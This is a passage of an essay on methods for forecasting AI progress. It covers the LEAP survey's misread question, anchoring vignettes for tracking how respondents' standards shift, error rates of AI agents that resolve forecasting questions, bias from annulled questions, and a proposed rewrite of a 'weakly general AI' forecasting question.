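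The difference between a forecast of AI and a forecast of a panel has already caused a mistake in print. LEAP's first report stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard noticed that respondents had not been giving probabilities. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that this confused three questions:

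- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

A forecaster can give different answers to the three questions without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel will choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her answer to the second question, whether the panel will choose "rapid", should be 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). For the third, which asks what share of the panel will choose "rapid", titotal imagines 57 panellists, of whom 49 would choose it if progress were rapid and about 11 if it weren't (the post's text has 13, but its results fit 11). Weighted by her forecast, the average is about 20 people, or 35%. That is her best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises squared errors. If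 the rule penalised absolute errors, her best answer would be 11 people, or about 20%.

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". This matches the question's wording, but some respondents may have answered a different question. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly about the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore can't support a precise claim about either AI or the panel.

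The institute's Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel. He argued that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" until somebody decides whether progress was rapid, and that a stubborn panellist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what the others will choose. He also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but not to ask only about that. titotal suggests also asking for the direct probability, and for the share of the panel that would agree if the respondent turned out to be right. The direct probability can't be scored, but the two answers together would show whether a forecaster had changed her mind about AI or about the judges.

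### Measuring standards in every survey round

Surveys can also measure respondents' standards directly. One method is to include in every round a few items that AI has already achieved, and to give a random half of the respondents a short, dated account of what it did. Suppose that 60 of 100 people without the account put an achievement in the future, and only 15 of 100 people with it do. Then about 45 in 100 hadn't heard of the achievement, and 15 knew of it but didn't think it counted. If the figures in the next round are 40 and 25, the number who hadn't heard has fallen to about 15, but the number who don't think it counts has risen to 25. That increase would be evidence of the AI effect, and an ordinary survey would miss it because it would show only the fall from 60 to 40.

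The other method uses anchoring vignettes, which people rate on the same scale as the real case. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed them for topics such as political freedom, where people interpret identical questions differently. The blog post *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives examples from health research, in which Paul runs 20 kilometres twice a week and Mary jogs four. Both questionnaires describe Mary identically, so if two people rate her difficulty in moving around differently, they are using the scale differently.

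For AI, a survey could describe two imaginary systems in identical words every round. System P answers exam questions well but forgets each conversation. System Q finishes month-long software projects and learns unfamiliar tools as it goes. Respondents rate both, and the best real system, from 0 to 100 for closeness to human level. These are invented results:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| System P | 40 | 30 |
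| System Q | 70 | 60 |
| Best real system | 60 | 60 |

Respondents gave the best real system the same rating in 2028 as in 2026, but they rated both descriptions ten points lower, so their standard has become stricter by about ten points. In 2026 they placed the real system two-thirds of the way from P to Q, and in 2028 they placed it level with Q. On the 2026 scale, it would have scored 70 in 2028. Its rating stayed the same because the stricter standard offset a ten-point increase from new evidence.

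This correction assumes that respondents apply the same standard to the descriptions as to the real system, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions in eight African and Asian countries and found that they failed in comparisons between countries. It would therefore be risky to use vignettes to explain why researchers who studied in Asia expect HLMI so much sooner than those who studied in North America.

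Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones is easier, because their understanding only has to stay the same over time. In *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, patients' ratings of the same vignettes changed little, which suggests that their standards had hardly changed. But *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes a long-term study whose researchers came to doubt that the method was reliable. They found that making one of the two assumptions more plausible can make the other less so. A detailed description leaves less room for different readings, but it also makes the imaginary patient less like the respondent, who may then judge that patient by a different standard.

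System Q may exist by 2028, and respondents would then rate it using knowledge that isn't in the description. A surveyor could reduce this problem by also using stored work from real past systems. Turnover is a bigger obstacle, since almost all the respondents changed between the first two rounds of the AI Impacts survey. To measure changing standards, a surveyor has to recruit people who will take part again.

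### Automated questions and missing verdicts

Careful questions take time to write and resolve, and AI can now do much of this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents checked them for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions. A few months later, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties.

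An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found that three should have been annulled because they had no valid answer. The automated system had given two wrong answers and missed two of the three annulments. From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that 4.9% of the automated verdicts are wrong. The annulment rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the automated questions are better than Metaculus'. Expert forecasters who rated another set rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

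The missed annulments matter most for AI milestones. The system annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, although the estimated rate implies nearly sixty, and the three Gemini agents would have annulled none. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. A judge like this would give a confident yes or no on a doubtful milestone. The agents also had trouble establishing that something obscure had *not* happened, which is the usual difficulty with questions about whether any AI has done a given task. AI was not one of the main topics in the question set, and all the questions were due within about three months, so the error rates for long-range AI milestones are probably higher.

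Automated forecasters may be more useful for testing a milestone's wording than for predicting when it will be reached. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. A question writer could give one of them a strict and a loose version of a milestone in separate sessions and see how far apart the predicted dates are. On AI progress, however, Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating AI, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

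Annulling a doubtful question can distort a platform's record, even if it seems fair to forecasters. Suppose a platform gives each of 100 AI milestones a 20% chance and 30 of them happen, so the platform has underestimated AI progress. If 12 of the 30 happened in ways the question writers hadn't anticipated, and the platform annuls them, 18 of the remaining 88 milestones happened, or 20.5%, and the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. The average Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.16, because each of the 12 annulled milestones would have scored 0.64.

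The bias can also go the other way. If contests tend to close before AI can win them, the annulled questions will mostly be about milestones that AI had not reached. Suppose that AI reaches 20 of 100 milestones, exactly as forecast, but the platform annuls the questions on 30 of the other 80. AI then reached 20 of the remaining 70, or 29%, and accurate forecasters appear to have underestimated it. Annulments are harmless only if they are unrelated to the outcome, which is unlikely when surprising progress makes the rules obsolete.

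Platforms could deal with this by publishing two extra scores, one counting every annulled question as a yes and the other counting every one as a no. In the first example, the true share of milestones reached would lie between 18% and 30%. With Metaculus' usual annulment rate of about 8%, the range would be eight percentage points wide, enough to hide a moderate bias.

### Rewriting the "weakly general AI" question

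Anthony's question can be rewritten with these remedies. The numbers in the new version are suggestions, and a writer could reasonably choose others.

| Part | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested and announced? | When will one AI system pass all three of these tests? |
| Conversation | A test of the type used for the Loebner silver medal | 100 paid judges each spend 30 minutes with the system and 30 with a person; at most 60 identify the machine |
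| Pronouns | 90% on Winograd schemas | Removed |
| Mathematics | 75th percentile on the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | One of ten unpublished papers written in 2026; the system matches the top quarter of 500 students who sat them that year |
| Game | 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours | One of ten unpublished games of the same kind, also with 24 rooms and 100 hours |
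| One system | Unified, and able to explain its answers | Same model, software and settings throughout; no human help; at most $10,000 |
| Tester | Anyone, or a credible statement by the developers | A named team, paid in advance, tests three leading public systems every March |
| Disputes | Anthony and two experts vote | A named referee rules only on whether the team followed the procedure |
| Date | First public description of the system | First day of the test round that it passes |
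| If testing ends | No rule | The question closes and forecasts are scored up to that day |

The new title doesn't mention general intelligence, so a change in what people mean by the term can't affect the answer. The pronoun test is gone because it is saturated and was a poor test of common sense. Unpublished papers and games replace the limit on training data because nobody outside a company could check that limit. The paid team matters most because waiting for a volunteer probably kept the old question open.

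The new version still has many weaknesses, one of which is that a machine can pass the conversation test by luck. If judges can identify a machine 70% of the time, it has about a 2% chance of passing. If three such machines are tested each year for ten years, the chance that at least one passes is nearly a half. Requiring a second pass with 100 new judges cuts the risk for each machine to about one in 2,000, but adds to the 300 hours a year already needed for the first set of judges.

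Keeping the papers and games secret is another problem. The team has to send them to a company's servers, so each can be used safely only once. If every system gets new ones, ten of each will last three years. Replacements would have to be equally hard, and somebody would have to decide whether they were. Annual testing also makes the recorded date up to a year late, and later still if companies haven't released their strongest systems.

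The most serious objection is that two of the three tests may already be easy. GPT-4 did better on SAT mathematics than the question requires, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. The answer could then depend almost entirely on whether a machine can pass as human for half an hour. Models trained never to pass as human would fail, however capable they were, and a system that passed might still be unable to do an office job. The new question would probably have a much earlier median than the old one, and comparing the two dates would not measure progress in AI.

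A question writer who sets precise criteria in 2026 has to guess which results will matter in 2030. There should then be little dispute about whether a system met the criteria, though people may still disagree about whether they were worth forecasting. A vaguer question judged by a panel stays closer to what people care about, but its answer also depends on how their standards change.

A platform could ask both questions and also ask how likely it is that most of a panel will call a system AGI within a year of the system passing the three tests. If forecasters' estimates fell from year to year, it would be because they expected stricter judges or had learned that the tests were a poor guide to general ability. The fixed descriptions and already-achieved items could help distinguish between these explanations.
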